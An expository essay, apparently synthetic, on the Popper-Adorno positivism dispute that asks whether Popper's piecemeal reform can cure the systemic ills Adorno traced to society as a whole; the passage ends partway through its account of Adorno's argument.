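# The Positivism Dispute and Whether Piecemeal Reform Can Cure Systemic Social Ills

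## The 1961 Tübingen meeting and the dispute that followed

The positivism dispute (German: *Positivismusstreit*) was a controversy among German-speaking philosophers and sociologists that ran from 1961 to about 1970. It began as an argument about how to study society and how far the natural sciences could serve as a guide. A political disagreement underlay this argument. One side thought a society could fix its faults a few at a time, through reforms whose results it checks as it goes. The other thought the worst faults came from how society is organized as a whole, so such reforms might not remove them.

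Four people did most of the arguing. Karl Popper, a Viennese philosopher of science who taught in London, and Hans Albert, a German philosopher and social scientist who took up his ideas, defended critical rationalism. Critical rationalists hold that nobody can prove a theory, and that knowledge grows because people propose solutions to problems and then try hard to refute them. Theodor W. Adorno, a philosopher and sociologist in Frankfurt, and Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the same circle, defended critical theory, the programme of the Frankfurt School. Critical theorists hold that a study of society must criticise the society itself as well as theories about it.

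Two more terms come from Popper's political books, *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), though neither term occurs in the paper that started the dispute. Popper supported piecemeal reform, which means changing institutions in limited steps, comparing expected results with actual ones, and correcting the errors. He opposed holistic planning, also called utopian engineering, which means remaking a whole society to one blueprint.

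### The invitation and the two papers

In 1960 the organisers of a German Sociological Association meeting, planned for Tübingen the following year, invited Popper to open a discussion on "The Logic of the Social Sciences", with Adorno to reply. *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology* (Adorno, Albert and colleagues, 1976) reprints both papers along with a report by Ralf Dahrendorf, who organised the session. Dahrendorf explained that the planners had chosen this rather dry topic on purpose. West Germany's professors of sociology disagreed about research, theory and their "basic moral and political attitudes", and a debate on logical foundations seemed a good way to bring these disagreements into the open. The organisers asked Popper to write in numbered theses so that Adorno could answer with sharp counter-theses.

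Popper wrote twenty-seven theses. The sixth, which he called his main thesis, describes the method of all science, natural and social: researchers try out tentative solutions to problems, criticise them, drop those that fail and provisionally keep those that survive. If a proposed solution is not open to pertinent criticism, they exclude it as unscientific, "although perhaps only temporarily". Further on, he argued that objectivity comes from a tradition in which scientists criticise one another, and does not require them to be impartial, which he said they are not. He mentioned poverty, illiteracy and political suppression once, as problems from which social research has started, but said nothing about how to cure them.

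Adorno's reply agreed with a surprising amount of what Popper had said. Popper had told a story about an anthropologist who sat silent through days of discussion at a conference and then announced that he had come to study the participants' "verbal behaviour", regardless of the merit of their arguments. Both men thought this absurd, and Adorno called Popper's objection "good Hegel". Adorno meant this as praise, but Popper probably did not welcome it, since he regarded Hegel as a disaster for German thought.

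Adorno's paper differed from Popper's mostly in what it added. Popper held that a problem arises when something we believe clashes with the facts. Adorno replied that the contradiction may be in the facts themselves. A liberal society, for example, professes freedom and equality while unequal power decides how people deal with one another, and a better definition will not remove that contradiction. He concluded that sociologists must criticise society as well as sociological statements.

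Popper and Adorno had been blunter in their letters before the meeting. Popper wrote that he believed we live in the best world that ever existed, and that Adorno did not believe this. Adorno repeated the remark to the audience. He supposed that Popper had exaggerated a little to sharpen the debate, but he accepted the description of his own view because he found it hard to believe that no society had been better than the one that produced Auschwitz. This could have opened a political argument, but by Dahrendorf's account, most speakers from the floor kept so strictly to the announced topic that their moral and political positions hardly showed.

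### Why the listeners were disappointed

Dahrendorf wrote that the discussion "generally lacked the intensity" that the real differences called for, and several participants complained of a lack of tension between the papers. At times Popper and Adorno seemed to be on the same side. Both said that a sharp border between sociology and philosophy would damage the two subjects. They also put theory ahead of gathering data and gave criticism the central place in science. Both accepted Popper's word "negativist" for themselves, meaning that they thought the task of observation was to correct theories.

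Dahrendorf judged much of this agreement to be verbal. Popper and Adorno's use of the word "criticism" supports his judgment, since the shared word could hide their disagreement. Popper meant a procedure that people can apply to any general statement, whatever its content, while Adorno meant bringing to light the contradictions of an actual society.

Dahrendorf noted that nearly every speaker also invoked an absent "third man", an approach that friends and enemies variously called "positive method", "empiricism" or "empirical research". Popper and Adorno both opposed this approach. That was awkward, because many in the room did empirical research for a living and found almost nothing in either paper about how to do it. Others wanted to reopen the old German dispute over whether social scientists may make value judgments, but they got little response from Popper and Adorno.

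*The Critique of Social Reason in the Popper-Adorno Debate* (2023) summarises a 2018 article in which Marius Strubenhoff offers an explanation for the missing party. German sociologists had been arguing with one another throughout the 1950s. Some worked historically and theoretically. Others did empirical studies, largely with the problems of rational administration in mind, and treated certain facts as fixed limits on what a social theorist could propose. The organisers invited Popper to represent the leanings of the empirical group, but he did not share its coolness towards theory or its belief in timeless limits on what people can change. This explanation fits Dahrendorf's report well because it accounts for both the agreement between the speakers and the frustration of the researchers.

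Looking back in 1970, Popper thought Dahrendorf had been right to be disappointed. The organisers had asked him to speak on the logic of the social sciences, and he had kept to that topic. He now wished he had attacked the Frankfurt School with the arguments of his political books, though he added that the responsibility for avoiding a fight rested "squarely on the second speaker".

### The closing exchange

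Politics came up at the end, by accident, when Peter Ludz, one of the participants, accused Adorno of having retreated to "a pre-Marxian position". This was a barbed remark to a thinker in the Marxist tradition. The Left Hegelians, radical followers of Hegel in the 1830s and 1840s, had attacked religion and the state in print, and Marx and Engels had scorned them for expecting criticism alone to change the world. Adorno largely accepted the charge. He answered that society had changed in a way that forces one back almost inevitably to the Left Hegelian standpoint.

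Adorno gave three reasons. First, the theory of Marx and Engels had hardened into dogma. Second, in that form the idea of transforming the world had become an "atrocious ideology" that served to justify the oppression of human beings. (East Germany had begun to build the Berlin Wall two months earlier, so most listeners probably knew which regimes he meant.) The third reason, he said, was perhaps the most serious. Marx could suppose that stating the theory might stir people to act. Adorno held that this had become "doubly impossible", because theory no longer roused anyone and the state of the world ruled out the kind of action Marx had thought was imminent. He said that anyone who behaved today as if one could change the world tomorrow "would be a liar".

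Popper called this pessimism, and said that it inevitably followed the collapse of over-extended utopian or revolutionary hopes. People who wanted less, and were content with small steps forward, could be optimists, as he was. His German term for this piecemeal procedure, *Fussgänger-Vorgehen*, suggests going on foot. He described himself as an old representative of the Enlightenment and a liberal, "even a pre-Hegelian one". Ludz had complained that Adorno had gone back behind Marx, and Popper was proud to go back further. He said that Hegel had destroyed liberalism in Germany, and that Hegel's heirs had lost the distinction between what is and what ought to be, which is needed to improve the world. He also thought it conceited to believe that we know an overwhelming amount about the world. We know nothing, he said, so we must be modest, and "since we are modest, we can be optimists".

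Reform first came up in a session on logic, when the discussion was nearly over. Dahrendorf remarked that only then did one notice the connection that had guided the planners in choosing their topic. People's views of what sociology can know go together with their views of what it is for and with their moral and political principles.

Adorno and Popper did not quite answer each other, and neither showed whether piecemeal reform could correct systemic faults. Adorno explained why nobody in 1961 could expect a theory to set off a transformation, which does not show that small steps fail. Popper guessed at the source of Adorno's gloom and argued from human ignorance. His argument counts against grand designs, since people who know little should not stake everything on one plan, but it does not show that modest steps would correct the faults Adorno was talking about.

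### Why "reform against revolution" is the wrong summary

Readers have often seen the dispute as another argument between reformers and revolutionaries. Szrot draws this comparison in *Popper, Adorno, and the Methodology Dispute*, a commentary on a 1990 article by Robert D'Amico, and says that the first generation of critical theorists embraced the large-scale structural change that Marx had championed. The comparison is fair to Popper, who favoured gradual change and feared what sweeping change would bring.

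Adorno fits the summary badly. At Tübingen he called the promise of an imminent transformation a lie and said that the idea of transforming the world had become an excuse for tyranny. In his prepared paper, he wrote that sociologists who give up a critical theory of society no longer dare to think about the whole because they "must despair of changing it". He objected to their resignation but did not say that their despair was groundless. He held that society as a whole needed changing, that nobody was then able to change it, and that people had to keep thinking about it anyway. Popper could fairly complain that this gives a reformer very little to do, but Adorno was not calling for revolution.

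Popper contributed to the misreading by titling his 1970 review of the dispute "Reason or Revolution?". In the essay itself, though, he describes his theory of method as a theory of scientific and intellectual revolutions, and says that intellectuals have a duty to work for a revolution of their own, in which rational criticism takes over the role that violence has played until now.

Popper and Adorno had both given up on changing the world quickly, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it. Popper's optimism makes sense if a society's ills are separate faults that people can find and treat one at a time. But if the ills come from how the parts of society fit together, someone has to show that treating individual parts changes how they fit together.

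### The quarrel over the name

No one in the dispute called himself a positivist. David Frisby, in his introduction to the volume by Adorno and colleagues, quotes Anthony Giddens's joke that the debate is like Hamlet without the prince, and doubts that any definition of positivism would satisfy everyone. In the broad sense, positivism is the view that knowledge must rest on observed facts and that the natural sciences set the standard for every other inquiry. The French philosopher Auguste Comte named it in the nineteenth century. The logical positivists of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active in the 1920s and 1930s, added that a statement about the world is meaningless if no observation could verify it.

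Popper had good grounds for refusing the label "positivist". His first book, *Logik der Forschung* (1934), attacked the Vienna Circle. He rejected its test of verification and denied that scientists build theories up from observations. He thought people had counted him as a member ever since because two leading members of the Circle had published the book in their own series. In the Tübingen paper he had also condemned what he called "misguided naturalism", the demand that social scientists copy the natural sciences by starting from measurements and generalising. He later noted that this seemed to be just what his Frankfurt opponents meant by positivism, and that they ignored his rejection of it.

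Popper believed that the word "positivism" first entered the discussion with Habermas's essay of 1963. This is not quite right, since Dahrendorf's report on the 1961 meeting lists "unmetaphysical positivism" among the names that people in Tübingen gave to the absent third man, whom Popper and Adorno both opposed. Habermas's essay changed the target by applying the word to Popper himself.

Adorno granted in a footnote that Popper and Albert kept their distance from logical positivism, and he once offered "scientistic" as a word that Popper might find easier to accept. But he thought the broader charge of positivism was sound. In his view, his opponents treated formal logic and scientific procedure as the final authority on what counts as knowledge, and never asked how society had shaped that procedure. Albert answered that Adorno had lumped together everything he disliked and then refuted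 a crude positivism that nobody in the dispute held. Popper and Albert were plainly right that they were not positivists in the narrow sense. The broader charge, that critical rationalists stop short of criticising society, is a serious one, and people can debate it without using the word "positivism".

### From a conference session to a book

Popper and Adorno wrote little in response to each other after Tübingen. Habermas and Albert continued the argument, much of it in the *Kölner Zeitschrift*, a Cologne sociology journal. They disagreed about whether critical theorists can test their claims about society as a whole.

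| Year | Text |
|---|---|
| 1962 | The two Tübingen papers and Dahrendorf's report appear in print |
| 1963 | Habermas, "The Analytical Theory of Science and Dialectics", in a volume for Adorno's sixtieth birthday |
| 1964 | Albert, "The Myth of Total Reason"; Habermas replies with "A Positivistically Bisected Rationalism" |
| 1965 | Albert, "Behind Positivism's Back?" |
| 1968 | Harald Pilot, a critical essay on Habermas's philosophy of history |
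| 1969 | The collected German volume, with a long new introduction by Adorno and a short postscript by Albert |
| 1970 | Popper, "Reason or Revolution?", a review of the volume |
| 1976 | The English edition, which adds Popper's review |

The way the 1969 book was put together annoyed the critical rationalists. Albert had agreed to a simple reprint of the exchange. When publication slipped by three years, he gave up a postscript of his own to speed things along, then found that Adorno had used the introduction to reargue the whole dispute. He settled for five pages, titled "A Short Surprised Postscript to a Long Introduction". Popper counted ninety-four pages by Adorno at the front and twenty of his own in the middle, and protested that nobody had seriously discussed any of his twenty-seven theses.

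Popper also wrote that the main issue of the book had become the accusation that his method commits a "positivist" like him to defending the political status quo. The Tübingen paper contained nothing on this. So in 1970, nine years after his remarks at the close of the session, he stated in writing that he favoured gradual reform, provided that the reformers control it by "a critical comparison between expected and achieved results".

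## Popper's case for reform in small steps

Popper worked out his case for gradual reform two decades before Tübingen, while teaching in New Zealand during the war. The shortest version is a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and Reality in Society", which leontrolski (2022) reposted in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, partly as a warning to programmers who want to tear software down and build a perfect replacement. Popper reused much of the lecture in chapter 9 of *The Open Society* and made the same case with more attention to method in *The Poverty of Historicism*. The former book began as a chapter of the latter, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

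The Tübingen theses leave politics almost entirely out, but they contain the premises that the political argument needs.

### Premises from the Tübingen theses

In his seventh thesis, Popper denied that anyone can prove a theory or even show it to be probable. Progress does not remove the difficulty, because each solved problem uncovers new ones. If this holds for physics, it holds at least as much for a pension law. A reform relies on a guess about how people will behave once an institution changes, and the guess may be wrong however able the reformers are.

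Popper's twelfth and thirteenth theses, in the volume by Adorno and colleagues, explain how scientists find many of their mistakes despite being biased. He said that several of the outstanding physicists of his day had founded schools that strongly resisted new ideas. Their errors still come to light because rivals are keen to find them, in what he called a "friendly-hostile division of labour". Such rivalry needs competing schools, journals and publishers, congresses where people argue, a tradition of criticism, and a state that tolerates free discussion. (Adorno thought Popper trusted these conditions too much, because the society that is supposed to protect criticism also shapes it.) Popper's theory of science therefore includes a political condition. A government that silences its critics loses its best means of learning that its measures have failed.

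The last premise is that deliberate actions can have consequences that nobody intended and often nobody wanted. Popper's twenty-third thesis gives sociologists the task of explaining these consequences. His example is competition. Competitors usually dislike it, yet it arises from their deliberate actions, so sociologists cannot explain it by asking what the competitors wanted. Popper (1970), in *Reason or Revolution?*, wrote that social theorists should try to anticipate the unintended consequences of our actions. Reformers' good intentions are therefore poor evidence that their reforms will have good results.

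Together, the premises favour caution. Reformers will make mistakes, some of which will surprise them, and they will discover these mistakes only if other people are free to point them out. They should therefore act so that they find their mistakes early, while the harm is still bearable.

### What a small step can teach

Popper began the 1940 lecture by stating his opponent's argument in a strong form. The argument was that a rational person decides on an aim before acting, and takes care not to confuse an intermediate stage with the final goal. A rational politician should therefore decide what the ideal state looks like and draw up a blueprint of it before choosing the means. Popper called this reasoning "convincing and attractive", and thought its appeal made it more dangerous.

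The politician Popper favors looks for the greatest and most urgent evils and fights those, whether or not he has an ideal society in mind. People can check whether something is an evil, because those who suffer can judge for themselves, and everyone else can hardly deny that they would not want to change places with them. Nobody can check in this way whether a blueprint for a whole society would make life better. Popper also had a moral reason for this approach. He thought that every generation has a claim, perhaps not to be made happy, but at least "not to be made unhappy, where it can be avoided", so the people alive now should not be treated merely as material for a better society later.

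Popper objected to rebuilding everything at once because nobody has the experience to calculate what would follow. He did not dismiss ideals as impossible to realise. He pointed out that people had once called it impossible to secure peace within a state, and states had done it. In 1940 he wrote that setting up institutions to prevent armed aggression between countries was "not even a very difficult problem".

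Defenders of blueprints can reply that if we lack experience, we should get it through large experiments, since we would learn almost nothing about socialism in a country from trying it in one factory or village. Popper agreed that an isolated village is a poor test, but he denied that experiments therefore have to be large. Reformers can carry out small ones in the middle of ordinary life. A new tax or penal law, for example, has effects throughout society without anyone remodelling the whole. Popper even counted opening a shop or reserving a theatre ticket as a small social experiment.

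Popper thought we learn most from "the alteration of one social institution at a time", because only then can we see how the altered institution fits in with the others. *The Poverty of Historicism* argues that a total reconstruction teaches so little because planners do so much at once that nobody can say which measure produced which result. Suppose a government changes ten institutions in one year and bread then runs short. Any of the ten changes could be the cause, and so could an interaction between any two of them, which adds another 45 possibilities. If the government had changed only one institution, it would at least know where to look first.

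Popper argued that engineers can design entire factories on paper because they, and others before them, have already made the mistakes. A new engine incorporates many small improvements to older ones, and no sensible manufacturer starts production without first building a model. Large plans work, he said, only "within the realm of these experiences". His objection to large-scale planning thus depended on the state of knowledge. He thought the necessary sociological knowledge did not exist in 1940, which leaves open that some of it might exist later.

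Popper also posed a dilemma for anyone who wanted to begin with one great upheaval and correct the details afterwards. He argued that the new society would contain many mistakes because its builders lacked experience. If they corrected the mistakes one by one, they would be adopting the piecemeal method, and the violent beginning would be hard to justify. If they refused, they would have to tear the new society down and start again, with no better prospects than before.

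Popper's argument for small steps is about effectiveness as much as kindness. Gladish's *The Society Most Conducive to Problem Solving* takes its theme from a passage by Bryan Magee, who wrote an introduction to Popper's philosophy. According to Magee, Popper believed that a society open to rival proposals, criticism and real change would solve its problems better, "regardless of any moral consideration".

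Generation Online's *Piecemeal Social engineering and the politics of the critical rationalist attack* raises the fair objection that Popper slides from claims about proper scientific inquiry to conclusions about what political change is possible. A method can be bad for learning and still succeed occasionally. Popper half admitted this when he said that a Utopian attempt might make progress through the excellence of its leaders, though he added that no rational method can secure such leaders. He established that people who rebuild everything at once will not know why they succeeded or failed. That is a strong reason not to risk a society on such an attempt, but it does not prove that every attempt must fail.

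### Unemployment insurance as an example

In chapter 9 of *The Open Society*, Popper lists unemployment insurance among the single institutions that a piecemeal reformer can plan, along with health insurance, arbitration courts and educational reform. He does not work through the unemployment insurance example, but invented figures can show how the method would work.

Suppose a country has a million workers. Its parliament sets up a scheme in which each employed worker pays one shilling a week and each unemployed worker draws twenty. The ministry expects 4 per cent of workers to be unemployed. At that rate, the fund will take in 960,000 shillings a week and pay out 800,000, leaving a surplus for bad years. The ministry also expects fewer unemployed families to fall behind with the rent. It publishes both expectations before the scheme starts.

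A year later, rent arrears have dropped as expected, but 7 per cent of workers are unemployed. The fund now takes in 930,000 shillings a week and pays out 1,400,000, so it loses 470,000 every week. The ministry has to find out why. Trade may have slumped, or the benefit may allow people to spend longer looking for a job. Officials can check both explanations. A slump would show up in firms' order books, and a longer search would show up as longer spells out of work in towns where employers still have vacancies.

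The correction depends on the answer. If trade has slumped, parliament can raise the contribution or let the fund borrow until business recovers. If people are searching longer for work, it can shorten the benefit period, or decide that a longer search is worth paying for because people end up in jobs that suit them. Whatever it chooses is a new guess, and the ministry will have to check whether it has the expected result. Complaints also help. Dockers hired by the day, whom the ministry may have overlooked, might write to the newspapers that the rules never count them as unemployed.

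If parliament had also nationalised the shipyards, replaced the currency and moved half the farm workers into the towns that same year, any one or combination of these changes could have pushed unemployment up to 7 per cent. The ministry would have learned far less from the same figures.

Reformers can never perfectly trace the effects of even a single reform, because other events, such as bad harvests and foreign wars, affect society at the same time. Popper's argument requires only that tracing effects is easier after one change than after twenty. A critical theorist will object that officials can correct an unemployment insurance scheme for decades without ever having to ask why the economy keeps putting people out of work.

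### How total plans silence complaint

Popper's other main argument against blueprints is that rebuilding a whole society requires "a strong centralized rule of a few", which is likely to end in dictatorship. Even a benevolent dictator needs to know whether the measures are having the intended effect, and this is hard to find out because people under authoritarian rule learn not to complain.

The problem is worse for a dictator with a blueprint. Reconstructing a whole society greatly inconveniences many people for a long time, so its leaders will hear endless objections, many of them unreasonable. They would never finish if they stopped for every objection, so they have to suppress unreasonable complaints. Popper thought that they must then "invariably suppress reasonable criticism also". As a result, they lose the information that would show whether the plan is working.

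Leaders who set out to rebuild society from a blueprint are also unlikely to live long enough to finish, and their successors may want something else. Ideas about the good society will probably change too, since the work will take place in a period of upheaval. A step towards the old ideal may then lead away from the new one, and people will have made sacrifices for nothing. Leaders may cling to the blueprint because people have already given up so much for it. By then, powerful people also have an interest in declaring the experiment a success.

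*The Poverty of Historicism* also argues that because planners cannot predict how people will behave in a society that has never existed, they are tempted to remake the people as well. Once they do that, they can no longer test the plan. If citizens dislike living under the new arrangements, the planners can always reply that the citizens are not yet fit for them, so no amount of unhappiness would count as evidence against the plan.

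Popper's language was much less measured in the published book than in the lecture. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014), he attacked the dream of a beautiful world as a kind of intoxication. He wrote that people who set out with the best intentions to make heaven on earth only succeed in making it a hell.

Popper also made a more sober argument in chapter 9, against Plato's picture of the statesman as a painter who must first wipe the canvas clean. Unlike a painter, who stands outside the picture, the statesman is part of the society to be wiped away, and so are the statesman's helpers and the institutions they work through. People also still have to eat, so society must keep functioning while it is being changed.

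Popper's case is weakest on evidence. He said in the lecture that gradual reform was the only method that had really succeeded "at any time, and in any place (Russia included)", but he gave no cases to support this. His account of why planners stop hearing criticism is plausible, and anyone who knew the Soviet Union of the 1930s could supply examples. It counts most against plans that a few people impose by force, and less against a sweeping programme that voters choose and can later reject. Against such a programme, Popper has to rely on the argument that nobody could trace its errors.

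### Two senses of "whole"

A critic may object that if society forms a whole, anyone who studies or changes it piece by piece will always miss what matters. Popper answered in *The Poverty of Historicism* that "whole" has two meanings, and that holists, his name for people who want to study or plan society as a whole, confuse them.

In one sense, a whole is all the properties of a thing, including all the relations between its parts. In the other sense, it is only those properties that make the thing an organised structure rather than a heap. A melody is a whole in this second sense. It stays the same when someone plays it in a higher key or more loudly, because we attend to the relations between the notes and ignore their absolute pitch and volume.

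Popper did not object to studying structures of this kind. He denied that anyone can study a whole in the sense of a totality, whether a country or a single room, because every description selects some aspects and leaves out others.

Popper thought it was also logically impossible to control such a totality. "Society" in this sense includes every social relation, even those between a mother and her child. Any attempt to control them all creates new relations that must be controlled too, so the task keeps growing. If a ministry supervises every workplace, for example, its inspectors form new relations with the workers, and other inspectors are then needed to supervise those.

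Popper argued that holistic planners end up improvising in practice, which he called "unplanned planning". When difficulties arise that nobody foresaw, they patch the plan. The result is still piecemeal work, but on a large scale and without the caution that makes piecemeal work useful.

Popper's distinction between totalities and structures undermines only some claims about society as a whole. Someone who says that we must grasp everything before we can understand anything is asking for the impossible. But someone who says that unemployment comes from the way wages, investment and credit depend on one another is describing a structure, which Popper accepts as a legitimate subject for science. Adorno's supporters could therefore accept the argument about totalities and still hold that the worst ills are structural, but they would have to specify which relations they mean.

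Piecemeal reform can also be ambitious. In the same book, Popper counted constitutional reform as piecemeal. He allowed that a series of small reforms might follow one general tendency, such as towards more equal incomes, and that reformers might in this way change what people usually call the class structure. He said piecemeal reform differs from holistic planning less in the size of the change than in the reformer's caution and readiness for surprises. A piecemeal reformer keeps an open mind about how far a reform will have to go, while a holist has decided beforehand that complete reconstruction is necessary.

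This makes Popper's position more attractive but also harder to define. If a reformer may change a constitution, the advice to alter one institution at a time is rather loose, and the larger the change, the harder its errors are to trace. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that the line between piecemeal and utopian engineering is difficult to maintain for a further reason. Popper treats the choice of means as a scientific matter and separates it strictly from decisions about ends. On Cornelissen's reading, Popper needs a broader idea of reason that can also assess ends, but his theory of knowledge has no room for it. The insurance example supports this to some degree, since the figures can show that people search longer for work when they receive a benefit, but not whether that is a fault in the scheme.

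### The charge that reform leaves capitalism standing

A Marxist could accept most of this and still think it irrelevant. On the Marxist view, the owners of industry hold the real power in a capitalist society, and the state serves them. Reformers may improve insurance schemes and arbitration courts, but they will never change the arrangement that makes such things necessary. Popper responded to this objection in chapters 17 and 18 of *The Open Society*.

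Popper agreed with Marx about a good deal, including that equal rights on paper did not protect hungry people from having to accept whatever terms an employer offered. He argued that unlimited freedom defeats itself because it leaves the strong free to bully the weak. Everyone accepts this about physical strength and expects the state to restrain bullies. Popper held that the state must restrain economic strength for the same reason, and he rejected the policy of leaving the economy to itself. On this question he differed from the free-market liberals who admired him.

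Popper disagreed with Marx about whether politics could control the economy. Marx had treated political power as secondary to economic power, but Popper argued that economic power depends on political power. Money gives people power only because the state protects property with laws, courts and police. Without that protection, rich people would soon lose their wealth to anyone with more weapons. On this view, citizens who control the state can also control the economy. They can limit the working day by law, and insure everyone against disability, unemployment and old age.

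Popper blamed Marx for drawing attention away from such measures. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review, summarises his complaint that Marx discouraged research into how people might design the institutions of the new society because he expected history itself to produce them.

The remedy is itself dangerous, because every intervention gives the state more power. Cornelissen quotes Popper's view that "all power, and political power at least as much as economic power, is dangerous", and that the most fundamental problem of politics is "the control of the controller". Popper therefore wanted legislatures to intervene through a framework of general rules wherever possible, such as a law that limits working hours, rather than empower officials to act as they see fit from case to case. People can know general rules in advance, watch how they work and amend them after public discussion, which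 allows for trial and error. Discretionary orders change from day to day, and hardly anyone outside the office can tell what the policy was or whether it failed.

In Chapter 18, Popper argued that the economy Marx had described, with almost no state intervention, had ceased to exist. He went through the ten measures that Marx and Engels had demanded in the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 and concluded that the democracies had carried out most of them, completely or to a considerable degree, including a progressive income tax, heavy taxes on inheritance and free schooling for all children. They had also taken steps towards social security that Marx had never thought of. Popper considered Sweden the most advanced example. He found it absurd to go on calling both the modern economies and the one Marx knew "capitalism".

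The argument about power shows that citizens can control economic power where they really control the state, but not that they have such control of the state. Owners need no private army to pay for election campaigns, buy newspapers or threaten to invest elsewhere. Popper knew that economic power can capture political power, and said that people must then fight it and bring it under control. But they would depend on institutions that the owners may already influence. A Marxist can also answer the claim about history by pointing out that Sweden kept most of its industry in private hands. Who is right depends on what one counts as the structure and on what reforms have done to it, and Popper's checklist cannot settle either question.

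### Revolution in theory, small steps in politics

Popper resented the accusation that his method bound him to defend the status quo, because he had made the same accusation against Hegel in 1945. He had read Hegel as teaching that whatever exists is reasonable, and had called this doctrine "moral and legal positivism".

Popper started from Darwin to explain how he could combine gradual reform with a revolutionary theory of science. Organisms evolve by trial and error, and when a mutation is a mistake, the animal that carries it usually dies. Humans have language, so they can put their guesses outside themselves, in books and journals, where others can show that a theory is wrong without killing its author. Thinkers can therefore be as daring as they like, since overthrowing an entire theory harms nobody.

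Popper left the other half of the argument unstated, but it follows easily. A reform has to be tried on people, and when it goes wrong, some of them lose their jobs or go hungry, much as organisms suffer from the harmful mutations they carry. People can be bolder when errors do less harm, and this rule supports both radical thought and cautious action.

Popper also understood Habermas to say that only practical critics of existing society can produce serious theory about it. He replied that he welcomed any critic, however revolutionary, who wrote clearly and modestly, but he refused to reserve the debate about reform for people who first declared themselves revolutionaries. He allowed that revolutionaries may have "a greater sensitivity to social ills than other people". But he thought that most revolutions, if not all, had produced societies very different from the ones the revolutionaries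 wanted. As the essay's epigraph, he chose lines by Robert Frost in which a total revolution only brings the same class back up on top. This is a shrewd choice against Marxists, because it suggests that revolutions also leave the social structure in place.

Popper's reply answers the simpler form of the charge, since he plainly wanted to change society. But the Frankfurt critics also argued that people who reform one institution at a time may end up preserving the order they hope to improve. The 1970 essay contains almost nothing on this point. Popper called the choice between revolution and piecemeal reform "the substantial issue" between himself and the Frankfurt School, but declined to comment on it because he had dealt with it in *The Open Society* and Albert had written about it since.

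### What trial and error needs in order to work

Popper's arguments depend on several conditions that must hold for piecemeal reform to correct errors, though he never listed them. Someone can accept his whole case and still doubt that a given society meets these conditions.

People must notice an error before they can correct it. Popper relied on those who suffer to report it, which works well for a harm like hunger that comes quickly and is easy for its victims to recognise. It works less well if the harm arrives slowly, or if people get used to what they have lost and stop complaining. Reformers must also say beforehand what they expect, because otherwise they can claim that they intended almost any outcome. In the 1940 lecture, Popper raised the happy possibility that politicians might one day look for their own errors instead of making excuses for them.

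Popper wanted reformers to change one institution at a time so that they could trace any error to its cause. But no single reformer governs a modern society. Ministries, firms and local councils all make small, individually sensible changes in the same year, and the effects mix. The result can be as hard to untangle as the outcome of a grand plan, even though nobody planned it. Popper could have seen this, since his example of competition describes such a result, but he did not turn it into an objection to his own method.

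The step also has to be reversible. Popper said that if a plan for a single institution goes wrong, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult". This is often true of a tax rate, but not of every small step. A council that tears up its tramlines cannot get them back by repealing the decision. People also come to depend on reforms, which makes them harder to reverse. Popper warned that powerful interests attach themselves to a Utopian blueprint, but they also attach themselves to a modest farm subsidy and defend it long after it has stopped doing any good.

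Finally, the critics need the power to act on what they find, because a government can allow free speech and still ignore what people say. In the introduction to *The Open Society*, Popper argues that only democracy provides an institutional framework that "permits reform without violence". He valued democracy less for majority rule than for letting citizens dismiss a government without bloodshed. A reform that weakens this power, however small it looks, is therefore worse than an ordinary mistake, because it leaves people less able to correct it or any later mistake.

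## Adorno's case that society as a whole produces its ills

Popper's method requires people to notice that something has gone wrong and then find the institution responsible. Adorno thought this search would often fail because the worst ills of modern society came from how the whole was organised, so they could persist even where each institution worked as intended. He argued this in his Tübingen reply of 1961 and at greater length in his introduction to the collected volume of 1969. He discussed what people should do about it mostly in essays and talks from his last years, when students who had read him wanted him to join their protests.

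### What Adorno meant by totality

Adorno called society as a whole the "totality". At Tübingen he said that it "does not lead a life of its own" above the people and activities that compose it. It lasts only because people go on working, trading, raising children and obeying laws. But he also held that nobody can understand any of these activities in isolation, because each depends on its place among the others.

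A baker would like to use good flour and pay her assistant well. A supermarket opens nearby and sells rolls at half her price, while her rent and loan payments still fall due every month. To lower her prices, she switches to cheaper flour, starts work an hour earlier and puts off the assistant's pay rise. She would have to do much the same even if she did not care about profit, because otherwise she would lose the shop, but someone who studied only the bakery might conclude that she was greedy. Her lower prices then put pressure on the baker two streets away. Each of them suffers the pressure and passes it on without anyone having ordered it.

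Adorno wrote in his introduction that everyone who wants to avoid ruin must respect the law of exchange, whether or not profit is their motive. He used "exchange" to mean buying and selling as the general rule of social life, which treats very different things, including hours of people's lives, only as amounts of value. He thought such an economy meets people's needs almost as a by-product.

Popper argued that no one can know every property of society at once, but he accepted that scientists can study structures. Adorno's account of exchange describes a structure, and he did not claim such complete knowledge. Still, his claim went well beyond markets, because he held that every social fact has its place in the totality.

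Popper could also explain much of the baker's behaviour. His twenty-fifth thesis recommends "situational logic", in which researchers describe a person's situation, including her aims and what she knows, until they can see why her action was appropriate to it. The baker's situation would include the supermarket, the rent and the loan. Adorno wanted to explain her aims as well. He thought that society forms people to the core, so the baker's wish to own a business and her shame at the thought of losing it also need a social explanation.

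Adorno did not think that everything in a market society follows from exchange. He said that such societies contain countless "non-capitalist enclaves". Parents, for example, do not charge their children for meals. He asked whether the economy needs some of these enclaves, particularly the family, to keep going. It might, since employers hire workers whom somebody else has fed and raised for years without pay.

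Adorno used the word "totality" to criticise a condition that he hoped people would escape. He wrote that "a liberated mankind would by no means be a totality". Popper's warnings about holists who want to take control of society as a whole therefore do not apply to Adorno.

### What looking at the whole adds to an explanation

In his introduction, Adorno gave an example from West Berlin, where many residents reacted with fury to student protesters in 1967. He thought the city's precarious situation did not fully explain why residents turned on a group that seemed to endanger it. Their common complaints, that students demonstrated instead of working and wasted taxpayers' money, had little to do with the immediate crisis. Nationalist newspapers printed similar slogans, but he doubted they would have had much influence if their readers had not already been inclined to agree.

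He therefore looked further, to widespread hostility towards intellectuals and people's readiness to turn their discontent on whoever voices it, and from there to the international power struggle over Berlin. His account matters in practice because a better press law might reduce the hatred if newspapers had caused it, but would achieve less if they mostly confirmed what readers already felt. Adorno admitted, however, that the connections were too many to be covered by scientific rules, and he gave no way of finding out how much each one contributed.

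Adorno also used the example of prestige. A sociologist can record that people rank surgeons above cleaners and classify the result as "status". Readers may then take the ranking as a permanent feature of social life. A sociologist who instead derives the ranking from power relations between classes presents it as something that could end if those relations changed. Adorno concluded that an apparently technical choice of concepts affects what people think they can change.

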